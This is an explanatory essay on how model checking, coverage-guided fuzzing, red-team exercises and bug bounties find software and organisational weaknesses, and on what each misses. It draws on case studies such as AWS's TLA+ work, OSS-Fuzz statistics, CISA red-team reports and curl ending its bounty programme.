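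In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip was found to give wrong answers to some divisions. *Computer-aided verification* (1996) reports that some people put the cost at $500 million. Intel then made much more use of formal methods, mathematical techniques that include model checking. The TLA+ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* includes an account of Intel's later work with TLA+, a language for describing designs. In the areas that engineers had checked before writing the detailed circuit description, only one bug in the chip's internal organisation turned up in the finished silicon. The engineers had missed it because they accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols. The account gives no comparable figure for areas they did not check.

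The best-known find in security concerns a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978, as Paulson (2022) recounts in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*. It lets two users, say Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. The core of the protocol is three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted for Bob.
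2. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob can read the first message and only Alice can read the second, so each seems to have proved who they are. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) modelled the protocol with an intruder who could intercept, replay and forge messages, and who was also a legitimate user of the network. The model checker found an attack that begins when Alice contacts the intruder. He passes her number to Bob, pretending to be Alice. He can't read Bob's reply, but he forwards it to Alice, who assumes he wrote it, decrypts it and sends him Bob's number. When he sends that number back to Bob, Bob believes he is talking to Alice. Including Bob's name in the second message prevents the attack, because Alice would see Bob's name where she expected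 the intruder's.

The protocol had survived for 17 years, and someone had published an incorrect proof that it was sound. But Lowe notes that an earlier publication had reported the attack. His paper therefore shows that a model checker can find the attack, but doesn't show that people would have missed it without one.

He checked the repaired protocol for one run between one Alice and one Bob, then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. But he had left out the steps in which users obtain each other's public keys, and an attack on those steps using old, compromised keys was already known. Such analyses also assume that the encryption is unbreakable. Paulson defends this assumption by arguing that no protocol could be secure if its encryption could be broken.

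Microsoft applied model checking directly to source code. Other companies write many of the drivers that let Windows control devices such as printers, and a faulty driver can crash the whole computer. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks whether a driver follows rules for using Windows, such as not trying to acquire a lock it already holds. The tool first builds a simplified version of the driver that tracks only a few facts. If the simplified version can break a rule, the tool checks whether the real driver could follow the same path. If it couldn't, the tool adds facts and tries again.

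The Microsoft presentation *Static Driver Verifier Finding Device Driver Bugs at Compile time* reports real bugs that Static Driver Verifier found in other companies' drivers, including one described as "impossible to reproduce". A later version of the tool reduced false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for one class of drivers, and Microsoft made the tool a required check for Windows 7 drivers.

Engler and Musuvathi argued, in a review cited by Post et al. (2009), that model checking misses many errors that simpler automatic code analysis can report. Post et al. nevertheless thought that, for critical software, model checking could provide valuable results that the simpler methods could not.

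### TLA+ at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, began using formal methods in 2011. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how Tim Rath applied TLA+ to DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. He had already tested the code with lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and run it under heavy load for long periods. His informal proofs had also exposed several bugs in early versions of the design.

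Rath learned TLA+ and wrote a model in a couple of weeks, then ran the model checker on ten machines. It found a bug that could lose data if certain failures and recoveries coincided with other work. The shortest sequence triggering it had 35 steps. Even if only two things could happen at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length, so it is not surprising that reviewers and testers had missed the bug. Amazon's engineers considered the sequence likely enough to matter because they had seen equally complicated combinations of events in their systems.

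Newcombe and colleagues list results for six designs:

| Design | Lines in model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 storage: network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 storage: moving data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB: replication | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS storage: managing volumes | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: data structure | 223 | No bugs found, 1 missed |
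| Lock manager: replication | 318 | 1 bug |

The published version, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), gives some evidence about sensitivity. One engineer modelled an algorithm with a known bug, which reviewers had missed and testers had taken months to find. Learning TLA+ and writing the model took him two weeks, and the checker then found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the team's proposed fix, which had already passed review, didn't work. The known bug made this a useful control, although an engineer who knows that a bug exists may model the relevant part more carefully. In another case, two engineers independently modelled the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same bug. The hospital teams using FMEA agreed much less, perhaps because they had to imagine the failures themselves.

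The engineers said they were sure other methods would have missed some of these bugs. They may be right about the 35-step failure, but no second team spent the same number of weeks looking for it by other means. Most success stories about model checking come from people who use, develop or promote the tools. Teams that try it, find nothing and give up have little reason to publish.

Early adopters may also find the tools easier than most people would. The 2015 article says that engineers at every level had learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks. A decade later, Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* says that many engineers outside the first teams struggled with it. AWS therefore also adopted P, a language in which engineers describe a system as components that exchange messages. This is closer to how they already think about their software. The S3 storage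 team used P when it changed the service so that customers would always read the latest version of their data, and eliminated several design bugs early.

### Gaps between the model and the running system

A model checker checks a model against stated properties. If it completes the search and finds no violation, the model has those properties. The running system may still fail because the code differs from the model, the model leaves something out, or nobody stated the right property.

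In the counter example, an engineer might model "add 1" as a single step. The checker would then find only two orderings, both correct. But the real system would still lose updates if the programmer wrote a separate read and write. When Amazon's engineers learned about TLA+, they usually asked how they could know that the code matched the verified design, and *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* gives the answer as "we do not know".

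In 2023, AWS built a partial remedy called PObserve, which checks whether the events logged by real systems, in testing or in live use, are ones that the P model allows. Brooker and Desai say this connects the design to the code. PObserve doesn't search exhaustively, though, because a log contains only the orderings that occurred. If the 35-step sequence never occurs in the logged runs, the tool can't reveal that the code mishandles it.

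The problem remains even for well-studied designs. Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, has a TLA+ model. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) describes problems in programs that implement Raft, and argues that these programs are only as reliable as their developers' assumptions. Antithesis sells automated testing of real code, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but it also credits formal models with preventing many bugs.

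Engineers may never model some parts of a system. The large AWS outage of October 2025 began with a timing error in the software that manages DynamoDB's network addresses, not in the replication design that Rath had checked. Other failures are hard to express as a broken rule. If a server slows down briefly, its users' machines may resend their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further. The server might eventually answer every request, but the service is useless in the meantime. AWS now studies such behaviour mainly with simulations, and Brooker and Desai say the tools for understanding it are still at an early stage.

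Model checking can miss a bug when engineers leave out the property that the bug violates, as happened with Amazon's lock manager. Safety properties forbid something bad, such as losing data, while liveness properties require something good to happen eventually, such as a reply to every request. The lock manager bug violated a liveness property, and the engineers had not asked the tool to check liveness.

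Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for failures of this kind in three research systems. The developers of these systems had gone further than model checking a design and produced machine-checked proofs about much of the code itself. Using code review and testing, the researchers still found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
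|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before writing the new copy, so a crash in between lost data |
| Stated properties | 2 | A check examined the wrong variable and could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | When part of the tool crashed, it reported that any program was correct |

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs. In a year's sample of 555 bug reports from four unverified systems, 12 reports, or about 2%, concerned the protocols. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the verified and unverified systems' bug totals, because the unverified systems were larger, had more features and were in real use. Still, the absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. In the unverified systems,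 70% of the reports concerned storage or management tools, so perfect protocols would have prevented few of the reported bugs, though possibly some of the worst.

The researchers also tested the stated properties by planting faults. They changed seven lines of one system, IronFleet, to disable its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification did not cover this and did not consider it a bug. Engineers could test an ordinary model the same way, by removing a safeguard and running the checker again. If the checker still finds no violation, either the safeguard is unnecessary or the engineers have left out a property that it protects.

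## Coverage-guided fuzzing: what automated search finds in software and what it misses

Fuzzing tests the real code, so it avoids the gap between a model and the code. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, runs the program on each and reports those that make it fail. Barton Miller and colleagues coined the term in 1990 for a tool that fed random input to Unix utilities. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they also record which code each input exercised and use that record to decide what to try next.

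### How the search works

Suppose developers want to fuzz a program that reads image files. They give the fuzzer a few valid images to start its collection. It then repeats these steps, often hundreds or thousands of times a second:

1. Pick an image from the collection.
2. Change it slightly, for example by flipping one bit.
3. Run the program on the changed image and record which code runs.
4. If the program fails, save the image and report it.
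5. If the program doesn't fail but reaches code that no earlier image reached, add the image to the collection.

The last step makes the search much faster than blind guessing. Suppose a bug appears only after someone enters a four-byte password. Each byte can take 256 values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords, and random guessing would take about that many attempts on average. But if the program checks one byte at a time, each correct byte leads to a new piece of code. The fuzzer keeps the input whose first byte is right and builds on it. Each byte then takes about 256 guesses, or about 1,000 for all four. At 1,000 runs a second, the search takes about one second instead of 50 days. (A real fuzzer would need somewhat longer, because it would waste some changes on bytes that were already right.)

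If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, a password with three correct bytes reaches no new code, so the fuzzer has to guess all four at once. Some fuzzers get around this by watching which values the program compares.

Developers also have to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the code under test in a form it accepts. The harness determines which functions the fuzzer can reach.

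The simplest oracle is a crash, but many memory errors don't cause one. If a program reserves room for 10 characters and writes an 11th, it overwrites whatever is stored next to them and may keep running. Developers therefore compile the program with sanitizers, tools that insert extra checks into it (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing*). The program then stops at the bad write, and the fuzzer can report it.

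### What OSS-Fuzz has found

The largest public record of fuzzing comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run since 2016 for important open-source software. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2025 OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects. These totals don't show how many bugs remain.

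Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs that the service reported between 2016 and 2020. The main groups were:

| Type of bug | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Mainly crashes the program or uses up its time or memory | 52% |
| Shows unintended logic, such as a number too large for its storage | 23% |
| Reads memory that it should not | 14% |
| Writes past the end of a reserved block of memory | 2% |

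The last group is the most dangerous, because an attacker may be able to use such a bug to run code of their own.

Of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz could trace to a code change, it found half within 5 days of the change. Developers fixed half of the bugs they repaired within 5.3 days of detection, but 22% of all reported bugs were still unfixed when Ding and Le Goues collected the data. About 13% of the reports were flaky, meaning that the same input did not reliably reproduce the failure, and developers left 86% of those unfixed. Some may have been false positives, such as reports that a program ran slowly when the only cause was a busy test machine.

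The five-day figure excludes bugs the service never found. Keller and colleagues later studied 44,102 reports and found that the median life of a bug was 324 days, with only about 2 of those days between detection and repair. The two studies probably dated the bugs' origins differently, so neither figure reliably shows how long a typical bug stays hidden.

OSS-Fuzz tests each project in short sessions, usually once a day. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) followed 878 projects through about 1.12 million sessions. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The rate fell below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed around 2% for more than 2,000 sessions.

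The early finds were mostly old bugs that had built up before anyone fuzzed the project. Many of the later ones were probably new, since an earlier study of OSS-Fuzz traced 77% of bugs to recent changes in the code. So if the rate holds steady at 2%, the fuzzer may only be keeping up with new bugs rather than working through the remaining old ones.

### Code that no harness reaches

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 vulnerabilities that the security researcher Antonio Morales found in 2024 in GStreamer, which many Linux computers use to open media files. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two harnesses, compared with 139 for the encryption library OpenSSL. Those two harnesses covered about 19% of GStreamer's code.

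Poppler, a library for reading PDF files, had 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But a popular document viewer that relies on Poppler also opens DjVu files, a format now much less widely used, with a separate library that OSS-Fuzz didn't test. Morales found a critical bug in that library, and a colleague showed that an attacker could use it to take over a computer if the victim opened a malicious file. In Exiv2, which handles the descriptive data attached to photographs, vulnerabilities survived more than three years of fuzzing because researchers had concentrated on the code that reads this data and neglected the code that writes it.

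A good harness can also stop working as the software around it changes. Görz and colleagues followed 9,609 harness versions in 342 projects and found that coverage fell only slightly on average when nobody updated them, but about 5% of harnesses lost more than 5 percentage points within six months. Fuzzing of the data-transfer tool curl was ineffective for about a year from late 2022 because OpenSSL, which curl depends on, no longer compiled in the test setup. The developers didn't notice because some of curl's harnesses kept running after the others dropped out. The true average decline is probably larger than the one measured, because the researchers left out harnesses that had stopped compiling altogether. About 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly for that reason.

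Google pays projects whose harnesses cover at least half of their code, though only about a third of the projects in the study reached that level. Rewarding coverage is reasonable, since in the million-session study it rose in 52% of the sessions that found a bug and in only 21% of those that found none.

But a high coverage figure can be misleading. Suppose the developers supply a sample file that already exercises 80% of the code, and the program rejects any file whose checksum (a number calculated from the rest of the file) is wrong. Almost every change the fuzzer makes to the sample will result in a wrong checksum. Reported coverage will stay at 80% even though the fuzzer tests little beyond the sample. Görz and colleagues have since helped OSS-Fuzz report how many useful inputs each fuzzer has collected, which would reveal the problem.

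### Bugs in lines that have already run

A fuzzer can also run a faulty line many times without triggering the bug, because the failure depends on the data. Morales gives the example of a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number supplied by the user. If a user sends exactly 4,312, the server divides by zero and crashes. A fuzzer ran this code 1,910 times without a failure, so the line counted as covered. Even if those runs had been independent random samples, they would have excluded only failure rates above about 0.16%.

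Coverage feedback doesn't help here. A request containing the number 4,311 runs the same code as one containing 5, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it and try nearby numbers. *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?* (Borgolte, 2026) describes a partial remedy from Borgolte's research group called StorFuzz, which also keeps inputs that make the program store new kinds of values. StorFuzz found 50 new bugs, some of them 14 years old, in seven projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested, typically for years.

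No feedback of this kind would have helped much in finding a flaw in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, which Chrome and Safari use. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw when it became public in 2023. In SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, the lead developer of the fuzzer AFL++ investigated why OSS-Fuzz had missed it. Two of the seven harnesses crashed when given a malicious image, so the harnesses were not to blame. But the image had to contain tables whose combined size slightly exceeded the memory reserved for them. Smaller tables did no harm, and the program rejected larger ones as invalid.

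A fuzzer would have had to guess about 20 exact bytes with no feedback on whether it was getting closer. There are 256²⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, ways to fill 20 bytes. The developer ran AFL++ on only the relevant functions for three days, in several configurations, and found nothing. Even when given an image with two-thirds of the tables already in place, AFL++ took about 40 hours to find the bug.

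SRLabs initially reported that AFL++ found the flaw unaided, but corrected the article after discovering that the starting files accidentally included a partly corrupted image. Anyone who tests a method on cases with known answers can make the same mistake of letting part of the answer into the test.

Fuzzers also miss bugs that need very large inputs or a lot of time, because they depend on running many small tests quickly. One bug in libxml2, a library for reading structured text, requires an input of more than 2 gigabytes, but the fuzzer AFL normally limits inputs to 1 megabyte. A bug in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers usually allow each run well under a second.

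### Wrong answers that crash nothing

A fuzzer may run an input that exposes a fault and then discard it because the program returned a wrong answer without crashing. For example, it would never report that a payroll program underpays staff by a few pence. Developers can supply the missing oracle by writing assertions, which are statements that must be true at a given point, so that the program stops if one is false. For a compression program, they might assert that unpacking a compressed file always returns the original. Broken assertions made up about 7% of the reports that Ding and Le Goues studied. However, developers can only write assertions for errors they have thought of.

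Tests on known bugs provide some evidence of this weakness. Hassler and colleagues planted over 100 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs and ran 13 fuzzers on them. The fuzzers were best at finding memory and resource-management errors, and worse at finding errors in numerical calculations.

The programming language also affects what a fuzzer finds. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry et al., 2026) compared 61,444 bugs from 559 projects. About half of the bugs in C and C++ programs involved mismanaged memory or other resources. Python prevents most memory errors automatically, and 79% of the bugs in Python programs involved the order in which code runs, including broken assertions and functions that call themselves without end. The median time to detect a bug was 27 days in Python projects and 3 or 4 days in Java and Rust projects.

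OSS-Fuzz classed about 23% of all the bugs as vulnerabilities, but fewer than 10% of the bugs in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Rust programs may have fewer vulnerabilities, or they may have kinds that sanitizers can't detect, such as a flaw that shows one user another user's files. Counting crashes can't distinguish between these explanations. Borgolte expects logic errors like the file example to become more important as developers move to safer languages, and argues that fuzzing will need better oracles to find them.

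### The cost of the next bug

Adding computers to a fuzzing campaign brings diminishing returns in new bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer could find the same bugs in half the time, but the effort needed to find each additional bug grew exponentially.

To see why, suppose each bug in a program is ten times harder to trigger than the previous one, and each machine tests 1,000 inputs a second:

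| Bug | Chance that an input triggers it | Average time, 1 machine | Average time, 10 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1 in 10 million | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| Sixth | 1 in 100 million | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Seventh | 1 in 1 billion | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Eighth | 1 in 10 billion | 116 days | 12 days |

In the 28 hours that one machine needs to find the sixth bug, ten machines can be expected to find only one more. Multiplying the number of machines by any other constant gives the same pattern. Attackers face the same diminishing returns. A defender who uses ten times as many machines as an attacker finds the easy bugs well before the attacker does, but gains only a small lead on the rare ones.

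At some point the developers must decide whether to stop. Marcel Böhme proposed a way to estimate the remaining risk in *STADS* (2018), using a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. The fuzzer counts the paths through the program that exactly one input has taken, and divides by the number of inputs:

chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ paths seen exactly once / inputs tested

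Suppose a fuzzer has tested 10,000 inputs and seen 150 paths, 20 of them only once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%. The fuzzer nearly missed those 20 paths, so it has probably missed others like them. If any undiscovered crash must lie on a new path, the chance that the next input triggers one is at most about 0.2%, and probably much lower, because most new paths don't crash.

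In one example in *STADS*, the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would still find a new path about every two and a half minutes. A small risk per input can add up to a large risk over a longer search.

The estimate applies only to inputs that this fuzzer generates through this harness. An attacker who builds a malicious file by hand isn't limited to those inputs, and the libwebp flaw was practically impossible to find by chance. The division by zero might not count as a new path, since the program runs the same code until it crashes. The method also assumes that inputs come from an unchanging source, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes what it generates as it learns. Böhme and colleagues later found that existing estimates substantially understated the remaining risk for such fuzzers,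 and proposed a more realistic estimate. Even so, developers learn more from such an estimate than from the number of days since the last crash.

### AI-written harnesses and AI bug-finders

An AI system could help fuzzers reach more of the code in projects like GStreamer by writing the missing harnesses. Görz and colleagues report that people still write most harnesses by hand, despite many attempts to automate the work. Morales hopes AI agents will soon do this work, but says a person has to keep checking coverage and adding harnesses until then.

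AI systems also find bugs, and inputs that trigger them, by reading source code. Borgolte discusses two examples that the AI developer Anthropic published about Claude Opus 4.6, its early 2026 model. In one program, the model noticed that developers had added a data size check before one call to a function but not before another. In CGIF, a library for writing GIF images, it found code that relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. This is almost always true, so a fuzzer that generated ordinary images might never have tested an exception.

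Borgolte argues that fuzzing could have found both bugs if people had applied it properly, with better harnesses and attention to the values in memory as well as the code that runs. On this view, AI systems do well because they look in places that people have neglected to fuzz. He concedes that fuzzing would not necessarily have been quicker or cheaper.

Borgolte is a fuzzing researcher judging from a few cases, and it is easy to say afterwards that a fuzzer could have found a bug. The AFL++ developer knew where the libwebp flaw was and still couldn't make the fuzzer find it without help. A fairer test would give both methods the same budget and old versions of programs whose bugs were found later, then count the bugs each method found and its false reports. The programs would have to be obscure or the bugs recent, because well-known flaws may be described in an AI model's training data.

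Developers can also combine the two methods. An AI system that reads code may report a flaw that no input can trigger, whereas a fuzzer supplies the input that caused the failure. For memory errors, developers can require the AI system to produce such an input too, and use a sanitizer to confirm that the program fails on it.

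## Red teams and bug bounties: paying people to look for weaknesses

A fuzzer can find a file that crashes a program, but an attacker may get in more easily by persuading a helpdesk to reset someone's password. To find weaknesses like this, organisations pay people to behave like attackers.

Organisations pay people to look for weaknesses in two main ways. A red team is a group commissioned to test a whole organisation, including its staff and the people who watch for intruders, by pursuing a goal such as reaching a bank's payment system. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, usually in software or a website. The outsiders choose what to examine. A bounty can attract hundreds of people with different skills, but it rarely shows whether anyone would notice a real intruder.

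### From Multics to live banks

In the early 1970s, a US Air Force "tiger team" attacked Multics, an operating system that many people could use at once. Karger and Schell, two of its members, recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that the team found significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than other systems of its time. They considered the individual flaws much less important than the team's demonstration that malicious software, such as a hidden trap door, could subvert the system's protections. An undiscovered trap door would remain even after every reported bug was fixed.

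The attacks led to a programme of security improvements. According to *Lessons for information security from Multics* (2007), a blog post by someone who worked on the fixes, Multics became the first commercial operating system to earn a B2 rating, a demanding government security grade.

The tiger team tested a computer system, whereas modern red teams also test the organisation around it. British financial regulators have run a programme called CBEST since 2014. Specialists choose attackers and scenarios that are plausible and severe for a particular firm, and accredited testers imitate them on the firm's live systems. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

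### The same weaknesses year after year

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests, in which the testers' tactics succeeded 469 times, or about 36 times per test. The weaknesses they exploited were mostly ordinary:

- systems without the latest security updates, or with unsafe settings
- weak passwords, or passwords stored in spreadsheets and shared folders
- accounts with more access than their owners needed
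- networks with too few internal barriers
- staff who fell for deceptive messages, and helpdesks that did not check who was calling
- poorly tuned monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack.

The firms had also rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and on average they scored themselves above their targets in every category. They gave their highest marks to day-to-day operations, which include detecting and analysing threats. The ratings and the simulated attacks measure different things, but the firms' poor detection in the tests is a reason to be wary of the ratings.

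British regulators wrote in one annual report that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences (quoted in American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*). The Bank of England warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying cause in place. If testers find a password in a shared folder, the firm can delete the file in a minute, but staff will probably create another unless they have somewhere better to keep passwords.

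The annual reports combine results from different firms, so a weakness could recur every year even if each firm fixed it permanently after its own test. To show whether individual firms fail the same way twice, regulators would have to publish matched results for firms tested more than once. Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) notes that regulators had previously shared CBEST results only with participating firms.

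The Bank also urges firms to hire different testers each time. A new team is more likely to find what the last one overlooked, but changing teams makes progress harder to measure. If the new testers report a flaw that the old ones didn't, the flaw may be new or the old testers may have missed it.

### Whether anyone noticed

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team tests for organisations that request them. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* explains that the team simulates real attacks to assess how well an organisation detects and responds to them. Four of its public reports cover five organisations:

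| Report | Organisation | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Infrastructure operator | Detected nothing |
| July 2024 | Federal agency | Detected nothing for five months |
| November 2024 | Infrastructure operator | Found early signs but did not act promptly |
| August 2026 | Government body | Received alerts but did not respond |
| August 2026 | Water utility | Isolated three computers within 20 minutes |

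The operator in the first report had a mature security programme, according to CISA (2023), yet its staff noticed nothing even when the red team tried to provoke a response. Some of its defences still worked, including a request for a second proof of identity that kept the team out of one sensitive system.

According to IT Pro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, the red team left traces in the federal agency's system logs for defenders to learn from, but the defenders eventually heard about the intrusion from the team itself. CISA (2024) blamed inadequate controls, poor use of logs and a bureaucracy that kept teams apart. The agency had also relied on known signs of attack, which made other methods harder to detect. In the November 2024 case, MeriTalk reports that the operator saw evidence of the first intrusion but didn't challenge much of what followed.

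The 2026 report is the most informative because CISA tested two organisations at the same time with nearly identical methods. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*, reports that testers reading the government body's security emails saw staff receive alerts about the intrusion but not act on them. Thousands of false alarms, some marked as more serious, had obscured the real alerts. According to IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, staff closed one genuine alert as a false positive because nobody could work out who owned the server. More sensors would not have helped much and might have made things worse.

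At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and security staff isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the test, insiders who knew about it gave the red team access to another machine. The team then reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before defenders caught it again near the network that runs the plant's equipment. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) points out that the team eventually gained full control at both organisations. The utility was much better at spotting the initial break-in than at spotting an intruder who was already inside.

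A security executive quoted by IT Pro said the difference between the two organisations "had nothing to do with tools or maturity" and credited the utility's better sorting of alerts. Her company sells security software, and a single test of each organisation can't rule out other explanations. We also can't infer from one success in five how often defenders notice attacks in general, because the organisations volunteered and CISA publishes few of its results.

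Still, few other practices measure detection this directly. The testers know when the attack began and what they did, so they can check how much of it the defenders' alarms detected. Most of the defenders don't know about the test, so they can't easily prepare for it.

### What bounties cost and find

Netscape, an early web browser company, started a forerunner of today's bounties in 1995. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined about three years of bounties for two later browsers:

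| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched vulnerabilities in security advisories | 28% | 24% |

Each programme cost less than $200,000 a year, and Finifter and colleagues concluded that both compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. A full comparison would also count the time employees spend checking reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found evidence that bounties are cost-effective, using data from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. Ng worked there, and outsiders can't check the results because the data are private.

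The US Department of Defense tried a bug bounty in 2016 with Hack the Pentagon, which covered five public websites for less than a month. More than 1,400 people registered and about 250 submitted reports. The department accepted 138 flaws as genuine, new and eligible for payment. The pilot cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 per accepted flaw, and about half of the total went to participants. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, estimated that an outside firm would normally have charged more than $1 million. No firm examined the same sites for comparison, and one might have found different flaws, or fewer.

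### Why hunters look for easy bugs

A bounty hunter is usually paid only for a valid bug that nobody else has reported. Suppose an easy bug takes 5 hours to find, pays $500 and gives the hunter a 50% chance of reporting it first. The expected pay is $50 an hour. A difficult bug takes 200 hours, pays $10,000 and has a 20% chance of success, so the expected pay is only $10 an hour. The company would have to offer $50,000 for the difficult bug to match the easy bug's expected hourly pay.

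Bounty hunters also need to prove what they find. They can demonstrate a crash or an exposed password in a few minutes, but proving that a company's security staff ignore alerts is much harder, and few bounties would pay for it. The red teams found that problem because their clients paid them to look for it, whether or not they succeeded.

Most companies pay more for severe bugs, which gives hunters a reason to attempt harder work, though severe bugs aren't always hard to find. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) found that critical bugs were more likely than moderate ones to be reported by more than one person, both in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The higher rewards may have drawn more hunters to look in the same places.

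Programmes also find bugs more slowly as they age. Maillart and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that the rate of discovery fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By this formula, a programme finds bugs about 40% as fast after ten months as after one. The later bugs earned higher rewards on average, but hunters still had reason to move to a newly launched programme, where easy bugs remained. Because each researcher tends to run out of things to find, Maillart and colleagues recommended that programmes keep recruiting new people. Newcomers already mattered in the browser programmes, where most people who earned a reward earned only one.

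### Machine-written reports and curl

Someone who submits a false report to a bounty programme usually loses only the time spent writing it. AI systems have cut that time to almost nothing, but the people who receive the report must still check whether it is true.

The effect was severe at curl, a data-transfer tool maintained by a small group of developers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports appeared to be worthless AI output and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people, sometimes for hours. If three people each spend an hour on a report and 5% of reports are genuine, finding one real vulnerability takes an average of 60 hours of checking. If 15% were genuine, it would take 20 hours.

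Curl first required people to disclose any use of AI and banned those who submitted obvious rubbish. In January 2026, Stenberg announced that the project would stop paying bounties at the end of the month. Since 2019, the programme had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. He hoped that ending the payments would give people less reason to send unchecked reports. Serious researchers would lose their reward too, though some report bugs for the credit or because they use the software.

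The platform HackerOne responded in 2025 by introducing a service in which AI systems and human analysts screen reports before the client sees them. Its competitor Bugcrowd said that year that it was receiving about 500 more reports a week but had not seen a significant rise in low-quality ones. A large platform can spread the cost of screening over many paying clients, which volunteers can't do.

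If curl had banned AI altogether, it would also have missed some real faults. In September 2025 a researcher used AI tools to produce a long list of possible faults in its code, checked them, and sent them in, which led to dozens of fixes. Programmes could make everyone check their findings by requiring an input that triggers the fault, or they could charge a deposit and refund it for honest reports. A deposit would deter people who submit hundreds of guesses, but it might also put off the newcomers that bounties depend on.

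### Would attackers have found the same bugs?

A bounty prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the bug before the company fixed it. Atefi and colleagues point out that some reports have little value because employees would soon have found the bug or no attacker ever would have. Researchers can't observe what attackers would have done, so they instead count how often two people independently report the same bug.

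In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 serious vulnerabilities and found that a second person had also reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the original.

These rates could be too high because researchers often follow one another's work, so some of the discoveries were not independent. An earlier version of the study also counted duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated, and correcting this and other errors lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about 3 percentage points. The rates could also be too low, because people have little reason to report a bug that is already fixed, so the count mostly stops when the fix comes out, and because records are incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in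 OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

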